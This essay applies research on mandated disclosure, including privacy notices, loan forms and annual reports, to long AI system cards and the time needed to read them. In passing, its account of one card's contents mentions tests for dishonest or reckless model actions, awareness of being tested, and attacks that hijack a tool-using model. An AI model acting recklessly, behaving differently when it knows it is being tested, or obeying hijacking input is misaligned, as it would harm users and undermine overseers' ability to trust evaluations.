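# What research on mandated disclosure implies for long AI system cards

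## Mandated disclosure and AI system cards

Mandated disclosure is a legal rule that makes a firm or person (the discloser) give standard information to someone else (the intended reader), usually to improve the reader's decision. A lender must state the interest rate and fees on a loan. A surgeon must describe the risks of an operation and the alternatives to it. In the United States, police must tell a suspect about the right to stay silent. The discloser handles such dealings every day, while the reader may face the choice once in a lifetime. Lawmakers reason that the discloser already knows what the reader needs to know, and that people who have the facts will choose better.

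A system card is the document an AI company publishes with a new model, reporting the model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. Companies began writing system cards voluntarily, but California law has required large developers to publish part of this information since January 2026. Several recent cards run past 200 pages. Lawyers and social scientists have decades of experience with long disclosures, much of it discouraging. Of the two main accounts in the debate, one holds that mandated disclosure fails almost everywhere, and the other tries to identify the conditions under which it works.

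### The case that disclosure fails

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred disclosure mandates, covering pawnshops, dog breeders, art dealers, travel agents, halal food and much else. They object to lawmakers prescribing a standard set of facts and expecting the recipient to choose well because of it. They accept that the mandates address a real problem, and they do not deny that information can help people decide.

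They argue that mandated disclosure depends on a chain of steps. Lawmakers must decide that a problem needs regulating and that disclosure is the best way to do it. They must then decide what the rule covers and how much detail it demands, and write the duty in words that disclosers can follow. The discloser must interpret those words, collect the data, deliver them in a usable form, and be willing to do all this. Then the intended reader must get the document, understand it, and work out what it implies for their choice.

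If each of these twelve steps went right nine times in ten, independently, all twelve would go right about 28 percent of the time (0.9 to the power of 12). These numbers are only illustrative, and they somewhat understate how well disclosure can work, because a document that fails most of its readers can still help a few, and a careful lawmaker will tend to get several steps right at once.

One of the professors' examples is the Clery Act, a federal law that requires some 6,600 American colleges and universities to publish yearly crime statistics for students, applicants and staff. Campus officers must count aggravated assaults by victim but robberies by incident, so holding up five people at once counts as one robbery. An expert who audits the reports said she had never found a fully compliant campus. Colleges report totals rather than rates, which makes a large campus look worse than a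 small one. A college that encourages students to report crimes will also record more of them and look more dangerous as a result. When the law still required printed copies, a visitor to the dormitories on delivery day found bins full of them. Almost all of this comes from a single article in a trade newspaper, and the professors chose the case to illustrate failure, so it doesn't show how often mandated disclosure fails.

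The evidence on readers is broader. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a test of three simple questions, such as how often a coin should land heads in 1,000 tosses. Among women of above-average literacy, 30 percent got none right and 16 percent got all three. Some states require hospital and surgeon ratings to be published, but in a survey of patients, fewer than 1 percent knew the rating of their hospital or surgeon.

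Even a disclosure that overcame all these problems would compete with every other disclosure. The professors call this the accumulation problem. They illustrate it with a fictional man, Chris Consumer, who reads every mandated disclosure he is given, including the warnings on his pills, the tag on his toaster cord, the towing company's form, the 3,350 words of terms on a news site, and two pages on the risks of a flu shot. The papers for refinancing his house might have been worth his time, but he falls asleep over them.

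In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of his book with Schneider of the same title, Ben-Shahar (2014) distinguishes overload, which is too much information in one disclosure, from accumulation, which is too many disclosures. Designing a document better can reduce overload but not accumulation. His example is the American mortgage. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, tested new loan forms and produced one that did well in its laboratory. But at a real closing, a borrower receives at least 50 forms, including the Bureau's, often totaling more than a hundred pages. Ben-Shahar compares attention to a common pasture that each lawmaker uses without considering how much the others use.

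Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt a standard defence of long documents, which is that ordinary people need not read them. According to this defence, if a few sophisticated customers read the terms and shop accordingly, the firm must offer good terms to everyone. They argue that if enough such customers existed, firms would disclose without a mandate to please them. People who read fine print are also untypical, and a firm can often spot them and give them a private concession. Consumer watchdogs are more promising as intermediaries, people who read a disclosure and pass on its meaning, as an analyst, doctor, journalist or auditor might. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider think that watchdogs rely mostly on their own product tests and on customer feedback, and would manage without the mandate.

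This last step is the weakest in the argument, at least for products whose maker knows things that no buyer can test for. A magazine can crash-test a car, but it cannot inspect an AI model's training data or learn how the model behaved inside the company before release.

The professors argue that disclosure can also do harm. Mandated facts crowd out more useful ones, because a patient who has sat through several required notices has less attention left for how to take the medicine. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for small and large firms, which favours large firms. A formally correct disclosure can also weaken other legal protections. American courts may strike an oppressive term from a contract if the firm hid it, but a signed disclosure form helps the firm argue that it hid nothing.

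### What the critics dispute

The professors' critics mostly accept the evidence about readers. In *Dismissing Disclosure?*, Radin (2014) finds it hard to disagree that people fail to read, understand and use what firms give them. Her objection is that lawmakers wrote many of these mandates in response to what firms did when they were free to design their own fine print. Customers read that fine print no better than they read a mandated form, and firms take advantage of this. Radin asks whether people who receive bad terms should be on their own once the mandates are gone, a question the book does not address.

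A reply in The Regulatory Review, a legal magazine, goes further and argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider have mistaken a symptom for the cause. People would dread choosing among 30 prescription drug plans even without any paperwork, because nobody can know which medicines they will need. On this view, the burden comes from the decision itself, and disclosure is a "fig leaf for not regulating".

The reply's best example is the "yo-yo" car sale. A dealer hands over the keys while the financing still depends on credit approval, and the buyer, who has traded in the old car, stops looking for a loan. The dealer can then push the buyer into a costlier loan or cancel the deal. Better wording on the form would not help much, because the harm comes from the transaction itself. The essay adds that working through every clause is worthwhile for a firm that makes thousands of sales but not for a customer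 who makes one purchase. It also argues for trusting intermediaries less than the professors do, since some businesses pay for their own online reviews and some drug companies withhold unfavourable trials.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider opened the same series of essays in The Regulatory Review with *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, which argued that a rule that does not work needs no replacement. That is right only if firms would write the same things without the rule, which Radin disputes. Both sides agree that a firm should not gain legal protection merely because it disclosed something.

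### When disclosure works

Six years before Ben-Shahar and Schneider's paper, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) gave a more hopeful account of disclosure. *The Political Economy of Transparency* examines eight American disclosure systems, including nutrition labels and corporate financial reports. It defines such a system more narrowly than Ben-Shahar and Schneider do. The discloser must give the public facts about its products or practices, in a form that allows comparison, and update them regularly. These systems usually aim to change what the discloser does by informing readers' choices.

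They say a disclosure has effects when it changes what people do in some observable way, and is effective only when that change significantly advances the purpose of the rule. For example, Congress required nutrition labels in 1990 to reduce heart disease and other chronic illness. If shoppers go on choosing cookies by price and taste, the labels have no effect. If they switch to cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have an effect but are not effective, because saturated fat raises the risk of heart disease. If enough of them switch to cookies low in saturated fat, the labels may be effective. Evidence that people read a document, or even acted on it, therefore doesn't show whether it did any good.

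Between the rule and its purpose lies what Fung and colleagues call the action cycle, the chain from disclosed information to the reader's choice to the discloser's response. They set it out in six parts:

1. Lawmakers create the disclosure system.
2. Disclosers publish new information.
3. Readers notice it and weigh it.
4. Readers act differently as a result.
5. Disclosers notice the change and weigh it.
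6. Disclosers change their products or practices.

Public reporting of medical errors is an example of how the cycle stalls. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and that some hospitals were ten times safer than others. It urged public reporting of serious errors, but by 2004 the state systems meant to do this had proved ineffective. Errors are hard to identify because it takes expert judgement to tell one from an unavoidable bad outcome, there are often few witnesses, and even the doctor may not know that something went wrong. Where report cards existed, most patients ignored them and asked their own doctor or their family. Many also had little choice of hospital, because of an emergency or the terms of their insurance.

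In this account, embedded information keeps the cycle going. This is information that reaches people when and where they already make decisions, in a form they can use. Readers must understand it and see that it helps them get something they want. It must also fit their habits in format, timing and place, as a hygiene grade in a restaurant window does. Labels on hazardous substances at work did little, partly because workers had few other jobs to go to and little power to change conditions in the ones they had, problems that a better label could not have fixed.

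The same tests apply to disclosers. A discloser responds when readers' behaviour affects something it cares about, such as sales or reputation, and when it can detect the change and interpret it correctly. A car maker that loses sales over a poor safety rating may need three or four years to redesign the car. A food company may blame falling cereal sales on a rival's advertising when shoppers want less sugar. Yet disclosers sometimes act before readers do. Food companies began introducing healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory, because managers tried to guess how customers would react. So a disclosure that few people read may still change how the firm that has to write it behaves, provided the firm expects someone to care.

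Both groups reject the idea that more information is always better, and both describe disclosure as a series of steps, any of which can fail. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's series ends with the reader's decision, and they judge disclosure by whether it improves that decision. Fung and colleagues also include the firm's response. They chose systems that were mature, well researched and backed by strong public mandates, which leaves out the many forgotten rules on Ben-Shahar and Schneider's list. Their work is therefore better evidence of what successful disclosure requires than of how common it is.

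### What a system card contains

The term "system card" is only a few years old. Fakier writes in *System Cards Go Hard*, an article on the blog of a company that sells AI testing tools, that researchers at Meta used the term first and that the first system card may have been the one for DALL-E 2, an image generator OpenAI released in 2022. OpenAI published one for its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic followed. The older "model card" describes only the model, while a system card also covers how the company deploys it, including filters and other safeguards.

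Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, is the longest card discussed here. Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is open to the public and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has some of these lifted and is available only to vetted partners. The card's contents list gives a fair idea of what system cards cover. The largest chapter, at 119 pages, assesses alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. It covers honesty, reckless actions, the model's awareness of being tested, and measurements of its internal activity. Benchmark results in coding, mathematics, medicine and other fields take up 56 pages. Another 42 pages deal with catastrophic risks, chiefly help with chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research. A chapter on the model's possible welfare takes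 up 34. Shorter chapters cover hacking ability, harmful requests, and attacks that hijack the model while it works with outside tools. The appendix ends with a list of websites blocked for one benchmark.

These chapters serve different people. A deployer (a business or public body that builds a model into its own product or work) might want the results on hijacking attacks. A biosecurity official would turn to the weapons tests, and an academic to the measurements of internal activity. A mortgage form has one intended reader with one decision to make, but it is much harder to say whose decision a system card should improve.

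Anthropic (2026), which wrote the card, says it also ran most of the evaluations itself and credits outside testers for the rest. The card for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a summary by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary gives METR's observations as of 23 September. By the time the card appeared in November, METR had published a newer assessment based on much more internal information, and it directs readers there.

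A risk report is separate from a system card and sets out a company's argument about how much risk all its current models pose together. Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release and a risk report less often. The card explains how the new model changes the last report's conclusions, so readers need both documents to get the company's full argument about risk.

Cards also change after publication. Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card on 11 June and again on 25 June. The first revision changed, among other things, the description of a disputed safeguard. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and six days later expanded the card's discussion of the alignment tests' limitations, adding that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

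OpenAI and Anthropic both use layered disclosure, in which a short summary accompanies a long document and each is written for a different reader. OpenAI's summary is a separate web page, *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which lists the main findings and links to the full card. Anthropic opens its cards with an executive summary, which is two pages long for Fable 5.

Such summaries can contain small errors that matter. In one of its corrections of 25 June, Anthropic changed the alignment risk in the Fable 5 summary from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the card. For the sixteen days before that, people who read only the summary got a different verdict from people who read on. Summaries can also leave out important information. Anthropic warns in the summary that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Only about fifteen pages later does it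 add that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the model.

### Length and reading time

System cards have grown longer. The programmer Willison, in *System Card*, counted 120 pages in the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and called it nearly three times as long as the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Mythos Preview card of April 2026 has 244 pages, which taejavu considered inefficient in *Critique of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. Two LessWrong reviews, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, give figures for the next cards in the series.

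| Card | Date | Length | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | a little over 40 pages | worked out from Willison |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 120 pages | Willison |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 244 pages | taejavu |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 319 pages | *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | more than 200 pages | *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* |
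| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | a web page, not divided into pages | OpenAI |

Anthropic's system cards grew roughly sevenfold in sixteen months. The latest, for Fable 5.2, keeps the same main chapters and has sections numbered as deep as 6.6.2.1.3, judging by the headings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review by a writer who covers most major releases.

Page counts depend on layout, so words are a better measure of the work. The text of the Fable 5 card, as Anthropic first revised it, runs to 516,834 characters. Two short passages average about 6.5 characters a word, counting spaces and punctuation, and at that rate the card has about 80,000 words, the length of a novel. An adult reading non-fiction silently manages something like 240 words a minute:

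80,000 words ÷ 240 words per minute ≈ 333 minutes, or about five and a half hours.

The estimated reading time depends more on reading speed than on the assumed word length. It is six hours at 6 characters per word and a little over five at 7, but almost nine for someone who reads the whole card at 150 words a minute, which seems realistic for a newcomer to such technical material. None of these figures includes time for studying the charts. The executive summary has about 800 words and takes three or four minutes to read. Even the reviewer in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, who reads these cards routinely, admitted to skipping parts of this one.

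A company about to build its business on a model could reasonably spend five and a half hours reading its card, but new cards come out often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In those seven months the company released at least eight models or pairs of models, each with its own card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 came out three weeks after the one for Fable 5, and the card for Claude Opus 5 less than four weeks after that. The cards for Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 alone add up to more than 760 pages. At the Fable 5 card's average of 250 words a page, they would take about thirteen hours to read, not counting anything a customer comparing suppliers would read from OpenAI or Google. Mowshowitz copes by concentrating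 on what is new in each card, which works for someone who has read the earlier ones.

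## Privacy notices

A privacy notice, or privacy policy, is a firm's statement of what personal data it collects, how it uses that data and who else gets it. Researchers have measured what readers do with these documents, sometimes to the second, so privacy is a good field for testing the two accounts of disclosure.

### Notice and choice

American consumer privacy law relies mainly on notice and choice. A firm announces what it does with personal data, and anyone who dislikes it can opt out or go elsewhere. McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, trace the model to principles that several countries adopted in the 1970s, when people worried about credit databases on mainframe computers. In the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, preferred it to new legislation because it feared stifling the young internet. A 1998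 report for the FTC found that 92 percent of US commercial websites collected some kind of data, but only 14 percent gave comprehensive notice of their practices. The agency pressed firms to publish policies, and more did so each year.

Economists had their own argument for privacy policies. A shopper cannot tell what a shop will do with an email address until spam arrives, and perhaps not even then. If shoppers have no policy to check beforehand, a shop gains no customers by handling data carefully.

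The model does not limit the length of a notice, and later laws gave firms more to include. Bambauer (2017) points out in *Are Privacy Policies Informational or Ideological?* that California and many other states required websites to have privacy policies, which in practice covered the whole country. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires firms to explain how they process personal data and what rights people have. Fines can reach 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Norval, Cornelius and colleagues (2022) note in *Disclosure by Design* that the same law requires firms to provide this information "in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". A regulator can prove an omission more easily than needless length, which is probably one reason firms' lawyers add more than they cut.

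The laws also overlap. In *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent*, Xian, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe how an American bank may publish one notice under federal banking law, another under California's privacy law, and a general policy for its website and app. California's law defines personal information more broadly than the banking law does.

### How much people read

McDonald and Cranor calculated what it would cost to take notice and choice literally and read the policy of every website once a year. They measured the policies of the 75 most popular sites, which ran from 144 to 7,669 words, with a median of 2,514. At 250 words a minute, a typical speed for someone with a high-school education, the median policy takes ten minutes. For the number of sites they had only weekly and monthly counts from the ratings company Nielsen. They multiplied the monthly figure by twelve and reduced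 the result to allow for repeat visits, which gave 1,462 sites a year:

1,462 sites × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year.

Reading the policies in full would take 40 minutes a day, when the average user spent 72 minutes a day online. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours a year, which does not follow from its inputs.) Skimming each policy for a single fact would still take 154 hours a year. McDonald and Cranor put the national cost of full reading at $781 billion a year, valuing working time at twice the average wage and leisure at a quarter of it. All online advertising in the United States was worth about $21 billion.

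The number of sites is the weakest input. According to Nielsen, the average person visited 105 different sites a month at home and at work combined, but the calculation uses about 171. Using 105 reduces the total to about 150 hours, but the conclusion still holds because nobody would spend that long on privacy policies either.

The estimate quantifies the accumulation problem, because each policy takes ten minutes to read but there are more than a thousand of them. A system card of 80,000 words is as long as 32 median privacy policies, but a company that builds on two or three AI models has only a few cards to read.

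In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) tracked the clicks of 45,091 households for a month on the sites of 66 companies that sell software online. Only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement for at least a second, and most of those left too soon to have read more than a small part. In the published version (2014), they found the same rate among 48,154 monthly visitors to the sites of 90 companies.

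Bakos and colleagues designed their study to test the defence of fine print that Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt, which relies on a few careful readers, whom economists call an informed minority. In one worked example from the economic literature, a third of buyers have to be informed before the market behaves competitively. Bakos and colleagues estimated that offering one term that favours buyers, maintenance and support, would cost a seller more than losing every customer who reads the licence. This would probably remain true with ten times as many readers, and perhaps even with a hundred times as many. They add that concern for reputation may still keep sellers honest. Their calculation also assumes that each reader is one small customer. An AI developer with a few very large customers would lose more money if those who read the terms left.

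Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, tested whether people read a document as well as whether they opened it. They invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms of service let NameDrop share data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to hand over their first-born child. Of the participants, 74 percent used a "quick join" button that skipped the privacy policy. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which takes about half an hour to read. Everyone saw the terms of service, which take at least 15 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Ninety-three percent accepted the terms, and 98 percent missed the clauses about data sharing and the first-born child. Since only 2 percent noticed those clauses, most of the 7 percent who refused the terms must have had some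 other reason.

The participants in the experiment were undergraduates in a communications class, according to Sovern's post on a consumer-law blog. Students may click through anything that looks like coursework, but a later run gave much the same result. York University's *service agreement sees internet users consenting to give up a kidney* (2022) reports that 77.6 percent agreed to the privacy policy without opening it and 83.4 percent accepted terms that gave up a kidney.

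Length was only part of the problem. In a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, Obar (2016) reported that most participants saw the notices as an obstacle to reaching their friends and praised the button that let them skip the notices. He doubts that shorter or simpler policies would change this and instead suggests outside help, like the help millions of Canadians get with their tax returns.

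People nevertheless say they want disclosure. Bambauer's subjects clearly favoured mandatory privacy notices, but they also favoured mandatory disclosure of every other product feature she asked about, including mercury in vaccines. The privacy notices did not change how much they valued a product. Surveys in which people say they want more transparency are therefore poor evidence that they would use the information disclosed.

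### Whether shorter notices help

Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested the effect of clearer privacy notices in an online survey about risky sexual behaviour, which they presented as part of an effort to develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Each respondent saw one of six versions of the same notice or, in a control group, a blank screen. The versions ranged from one that followed none of the usual advice on clear titles, concrete examples, active language and readable type to one that followed all of it. The notice disclosed that the researchers would sell respondents' answers, give them to insurers and not lock them up.

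The privacy policy's format had "little or no effect" on what respondents understood, what rights they thought they had or how much they revealed. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, Chilton recalls that both the people who saw the policy and those who saw a blank screen were very pleased with it.

Because Ben-Shahar was a known critic of disclosure, he and Chilton circulated a draft before collecting any data, so that colleagues would not suspect them of adjusting the test to fit the result. The setting still made an effect unlikely. Respondents could not switch to a more private survey, so they could protect themselves only by withholding answers. A year later, in testimony to Congress, Ben-Shahar (2017) said that simplified privacy disclosures "will have no effect on the behavior of consumers", a broader claim than one survey can support.

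Redesign seemed to help in a user study by Norval and colleagues of the copies of personal data that Europeans can request from a firm. These copies often arrive as raw technical files. Participants found a redesigned version easier to use and felt more confident that they understood it, though confidence is weaker evidence than a comprehension test. Someone who has requested a file also already wants to read it, unlike someone joining a social network.

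The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires American financial institutions to give customers a privacy notice every year. Hochhauser (2001), in *Lost in the Fine Print*, analysed 60 of the first notices and found that they required a reading level of three or four years of college, while the usual recommendation for the general public is junior high school level. Such criticism led to a project to design a standard notice, documented in Kleimann Communication Group's *Evolution of a Prototype Financial Privacy Notice* (2006). The model form that banks now use has two pages. A table on the first page lists up to seven purposes for sharing data and shows, for each one, whether the bank shares data and whether the customer can limit that sharing.

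The model form went through consumer testing, and its layout is the same from bank to bank. Xian and colleagues also found fewer breaches of the rules than a study had found ten years earlier. But the form covers only information connected with financial products, and banks now collect much more through websites and apps. Of roughly 2,070 large banks, 45.3 percent had more than one privacy policy. Among these, 55.2 percent (a quarter of all the banks in the study) stated on the model form that they did not share data with third parties for marketing, but disclosed such sharing in another policy. Both statements may be correct within their legal scope, but a customer who reads only the clear two-page form will wrongly conclude that the bank does not share data in this way. To learn that it does, the customer has to read all the bank's policies, which at a typical bank still requires a college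 education, as the first notices did in 2001. The largest banks have the longest and hardest texts.

App stores reduced the privacy notice to a label. According to *Which Code Statements Implement Privacy Behaviors in Android Applications?* (2025), academic researchers proposed a privacy version of the nutrition label in 2009, Apple adopted it in 2020, and Google did so in 2022. Developers fill in the labels themselves, and nobody systematically checks Google's labels against what the apps do.

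*Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) compared the labels of 6,051 Android apps with the same apps' privacy policies, using a language model to extract the types of data from each policy. About a third of the entries disagreed, and more than 90 percent of the apps had at least one mismatch, usually because the label omitted something in the policy. *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026) found the same pattern in 2,047 Spanish apps. Some of these mismatches may not be labeling errors, because many policies contain only a vague statement that the firm may share information, and Khatun and Bello took this to cover every type of data the app collects.

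Studies of what apps transmit avoid that difficulty. *AVP-Inspect* (2026), a study of apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset, found 1,127 instances of an app collecting a type of data that its label left out, which made up 63.1 percent of the violations. In other cases the developer had explicitly denied collecting the data. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study in which 81 percent of nearly 5,000 Android apps misrepresented their practices. Ignorance may explain much of this, because developers build in advertising networks and other outside code without knowing everything it collects.

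These recent studies show that a short version needs its own checks. In a similar but small case, Anthropic had to correct the risk level in its Fable 5 summary. The studies measure documents and data traffic, so they do not show whether more people read a label than a policy.

### A rating beside the price

In one experiment, privacy information did change what people bought. Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2007), in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, used a shopping search engine that could process privacy policies written in a standard machine-readable format. It displayed four small boxes next to a search result, and more green boxes meant the shop's policy more closely matched a preset list of privacy preferences.

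Participants came to a laboratory in Pittsburgh and used their own credit cards to buy a pack of batteries and a vibrator, each about $15, from real online shops. The researchers paid them $45 and let them keep the change, so they kept less if they paid more for privacy. The cheapest shop came first in the results and had no privacy rating. The next three had progressively better ratings at slightly higher prices, and the best-rated shop charged about 75 cents more than the cheapest. One group saw these ratings, displayed as boxes. A second group saw the same boxes but learned that they rated access for people with impaired sight, and a third saw no boxes.

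INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011), a press release from the society that published the final paper, reports that 47.4 percent of people who saw the privacy rating bought batteries from the shop with the best privacy, against 5.6 percent of those who saw no boxes. For the vibrator, the figures were 33.3 percent and zero. People who saw the rating paid on average about 60 cents, or 4 percent, more per item. The boxes that supposedly rated accessibility made no significant difference, so shoppers were responding to what the boxes meant and not just to a green symbol.

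The experiment was small, with 16 people per group in the original design. Tsai and colleagues had screened out the eighth of applicants who cared least about privacy, and participants had a sheet beside them that explained the boxes. The experiment shows that privacy information can work, under good conditions, on people who already care about privacy.

Those conditions were very different from those in Ben-Shahar and Chilton's survey. The shoppers saw the rating before they chose a shop, when acting on it took no extra effort. They could compare several shops on one scale without knowing what a good privacy policy looks like. If they disliked a shop's rating, they could buy the same batteries from another shop for a few cents more. This is close to what Fung and colleagues mean by embedded information.

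*Timing is everything?* (Egelman, Tsai and colleagues, 2009) provides direct evidence that timing matters. Changing when the privacy rating appeared changed how much extra shoppers would pay, though timing mattered less to people willing to look at several sites. The evidence that comparison and a real alternative matter is weaker, because it comes from contrasting two experiments that also differed in their participants and stakes.

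In the shopping experiment, software read the privacy policies so that shoppers didn't have to. It could only do this for shops that published their policies in the special format, and innovations-report's *Online shoppers will pay extra to protect privacy* reports that about 10 percent of websites did so. The rating could also be wrong if the policy it was based on was untrue.

A study of cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask permission to track a visitor, also supports reducing the work people have to do. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin found that letting people make one choice in their browser, instead of deciding again on every site, would bring much larger gains than better banner design.

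### What a notice does for the firm

A notice can be useful to a firm even if no customer reads it, because a click on "I agree" records consent. Some acts are lawful only with consent. Bambauer points out that surgery counts as battery if the patient does not know the material risks, and that US law prohibits secretly intercepting a phone call. A warning can also let a manufacturer sell a product that might otherwise be illegal. Consent protects firms less in privacy, since American firms don't need it for much of what they do, such as collecting browsing data. When they do need it, they have a reason to word the permission broadly and make agreeing quick. Obar argues in ProMarket that sign-up screens like NameDrop's serve the provider by hurrying people past the notice and into the parts of the site that make money.

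Customers also tend to read privacy policies more favorably to firms than the text warrants. In an experiment described by the University of Chicago Law School, Kugler and Strahilevitz showed 1,441 Americans excerpts from privacy policies on Facebook's facial recognition and Google's scanning of email. Some read older wording that had proved too vague to convey the practice and others read explicit wording, but the change in wording made no measurable difference. Many in both groups found the practices highly intrusive and still believed they had agreed to them. Tsai and colleagues cite a survey in which most Americans who had seen privacy policies thought a link to one meant the site protected their data.

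A privacy policy can also bind the firm that publishes it, even if no law required the policy, because the FTC treats a broken promise in one as deception. According to Bambauer, cases over such promises made up much of the agency's privacy enforcement as of 2017. In a case that McDonald and Cranor recount, the FTC argued that CartManager had acted unfairly by violating its clients' privacy policies, though it had none of its own. CartManager supplied shopping-cart software to online shops that had promised not to sell their customers' data, and it secretly rented out the customer lists.

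This kind of enforcement needs only one regulator to read the policy after something has gone wrong, so it does not depend on ordinary readers. A long, specific document gives that regulator more useful information than a label does.

Holding firms to their privacy notices also gives them a reason to promise little. A firm that reserves the right to share data with unnamed "partners" has made hardly any promise that it could break. In *Understanding Privacy Policies*, Marotta-Wurgler found that the average policy complied with 39 percent of the guidelines that the FTC had issued in 2012, and that firms were less likely to include terms that cost them money or restricted what they could do. Bambauer thinks that the FTC promotes disclosure partly to push firms towards better practices, whether or not consumers react. Marotta-Wurgler found no evidence that firms had updated their policies in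 response to the guidelines, which suggests that the guidelines alone did not achieve this.

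## Securities prospectuses and annual reports

A prospectus is the document a company gives investors when it offers them new shares or bonds. It describes the business, its finances and managers, the terms of the offer and the risks. An annual report contains much of the same information for a company whose securities investors already hold, and American companies file theirs with the government on Form 10-K. Small investors rarely read either document, much as they rarely read privacy policies. But shares have the same market price for people who have studied the report and people who have not, so what a few readers learn can protect the rest.

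### The Acts of 1933 and 1934

After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which requires a company offering securities to the public to register them and give buyers a prospectus. Officials do not judge whether the investment is good, so a company may sell shares in a hopeless business as long as it describes the business accurately. Buyers can sue if the registration documents misstate or omit something important.

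The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and required companies listed on a stock exchange to keep reporting after selling their securities. They now file one annual and three quarterly reports a year. According to Governance Intelligence, Regulation S-K sets out what companies must disclose outside the financial statements, including descriptions of the business, its risks, lawsuits and executive pay.

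The legal test for what matters in these documents is materiality. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In the same case, Justice Thurgood Marshall warned against burying shareholders in trivial information. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (January 2026), Paul Atkins argued that the rules now produce a lot of trivial information.

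### How annual reports doubled in length

*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) analysed 75,991 annual reports from 10,452 companies and found that the median length grew from 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. At 240 words a minute, a report of the 2013 length takes about three and a half hours to read. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) cites General Electric's report for 2014, which had 257 pages and 103,484 words. The Fable 5 system card has more words than the median 2013 report but fewer than General Electric's.

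The text also got worse by the usual measures. In the median report, the number of words in sentences that appeared more than once rose from about 800 in 1996 to almost 3,300 in 2013. Text carried over from the previous year tripled, as did boilerplate, the stock phrases that appear in most companies' reports. Names, dates and figures became rarer relative to length. A reader would need about 21 years of education to follow the median report, according to a standard formula based on long words and long sentences.

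To find out what the extra words were about, Dyer and colleagues used software that groups words into topics by which ones tend to occur together. They chose 150 topics and checked that the groupings made sense to people by showing research assistants five words from one topic and a sixth that didn't belong, and asking them to pick out the sixth. Three topics accounted for virtually all the growth: estimates of what assets are currently worth, the company's internal checks on its own accounts, and risk factors. Each grew sharply when a new requirement took effect. The requirements were, respectively, an accounting standard on fair value, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and a 2005 SEC rule that extended risk factors from prospectuses to annual reports.

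Other explanations had little support. The trend was much the same for a fixed set of companies, and it remained after Dyer and colleagues controlled for size, complexity, losses and, in a smaller sample, the risk of lawsuits. That last test compares companies with one another, so it would not detect a fear of lawsuits that all of them share. Companies wrote more on the three topics even when the new rules had little to do with their business, and much of what they wrote was especially generic. The rules required companies to address these subjects, but the companies and their lawyers chose how to do it.

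Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, advises caution about drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in the study by Dyer and colleagues, because its scope was so broad. The study also did not measure whether the text was useful. Repetition, for instance, may help an analyst who reads only one section of the report.

### How few people open them

The SEC publishes filings on EDGAR, a free website whose server logs show how often people request them. Loughran and McDonald (2017) examined the logs for 2003 to 2012 in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*. Investors requested the average listed company's annual report only 28.4 times in total on the day of filing and the day after. The median company had nine requests on the filing day (paper quoted in Advisor Perspectives, 2018). Companies without publicly traded shares received almost as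 many requests as companies with them, which suggests that people choosing stocks account for little of the traffic.

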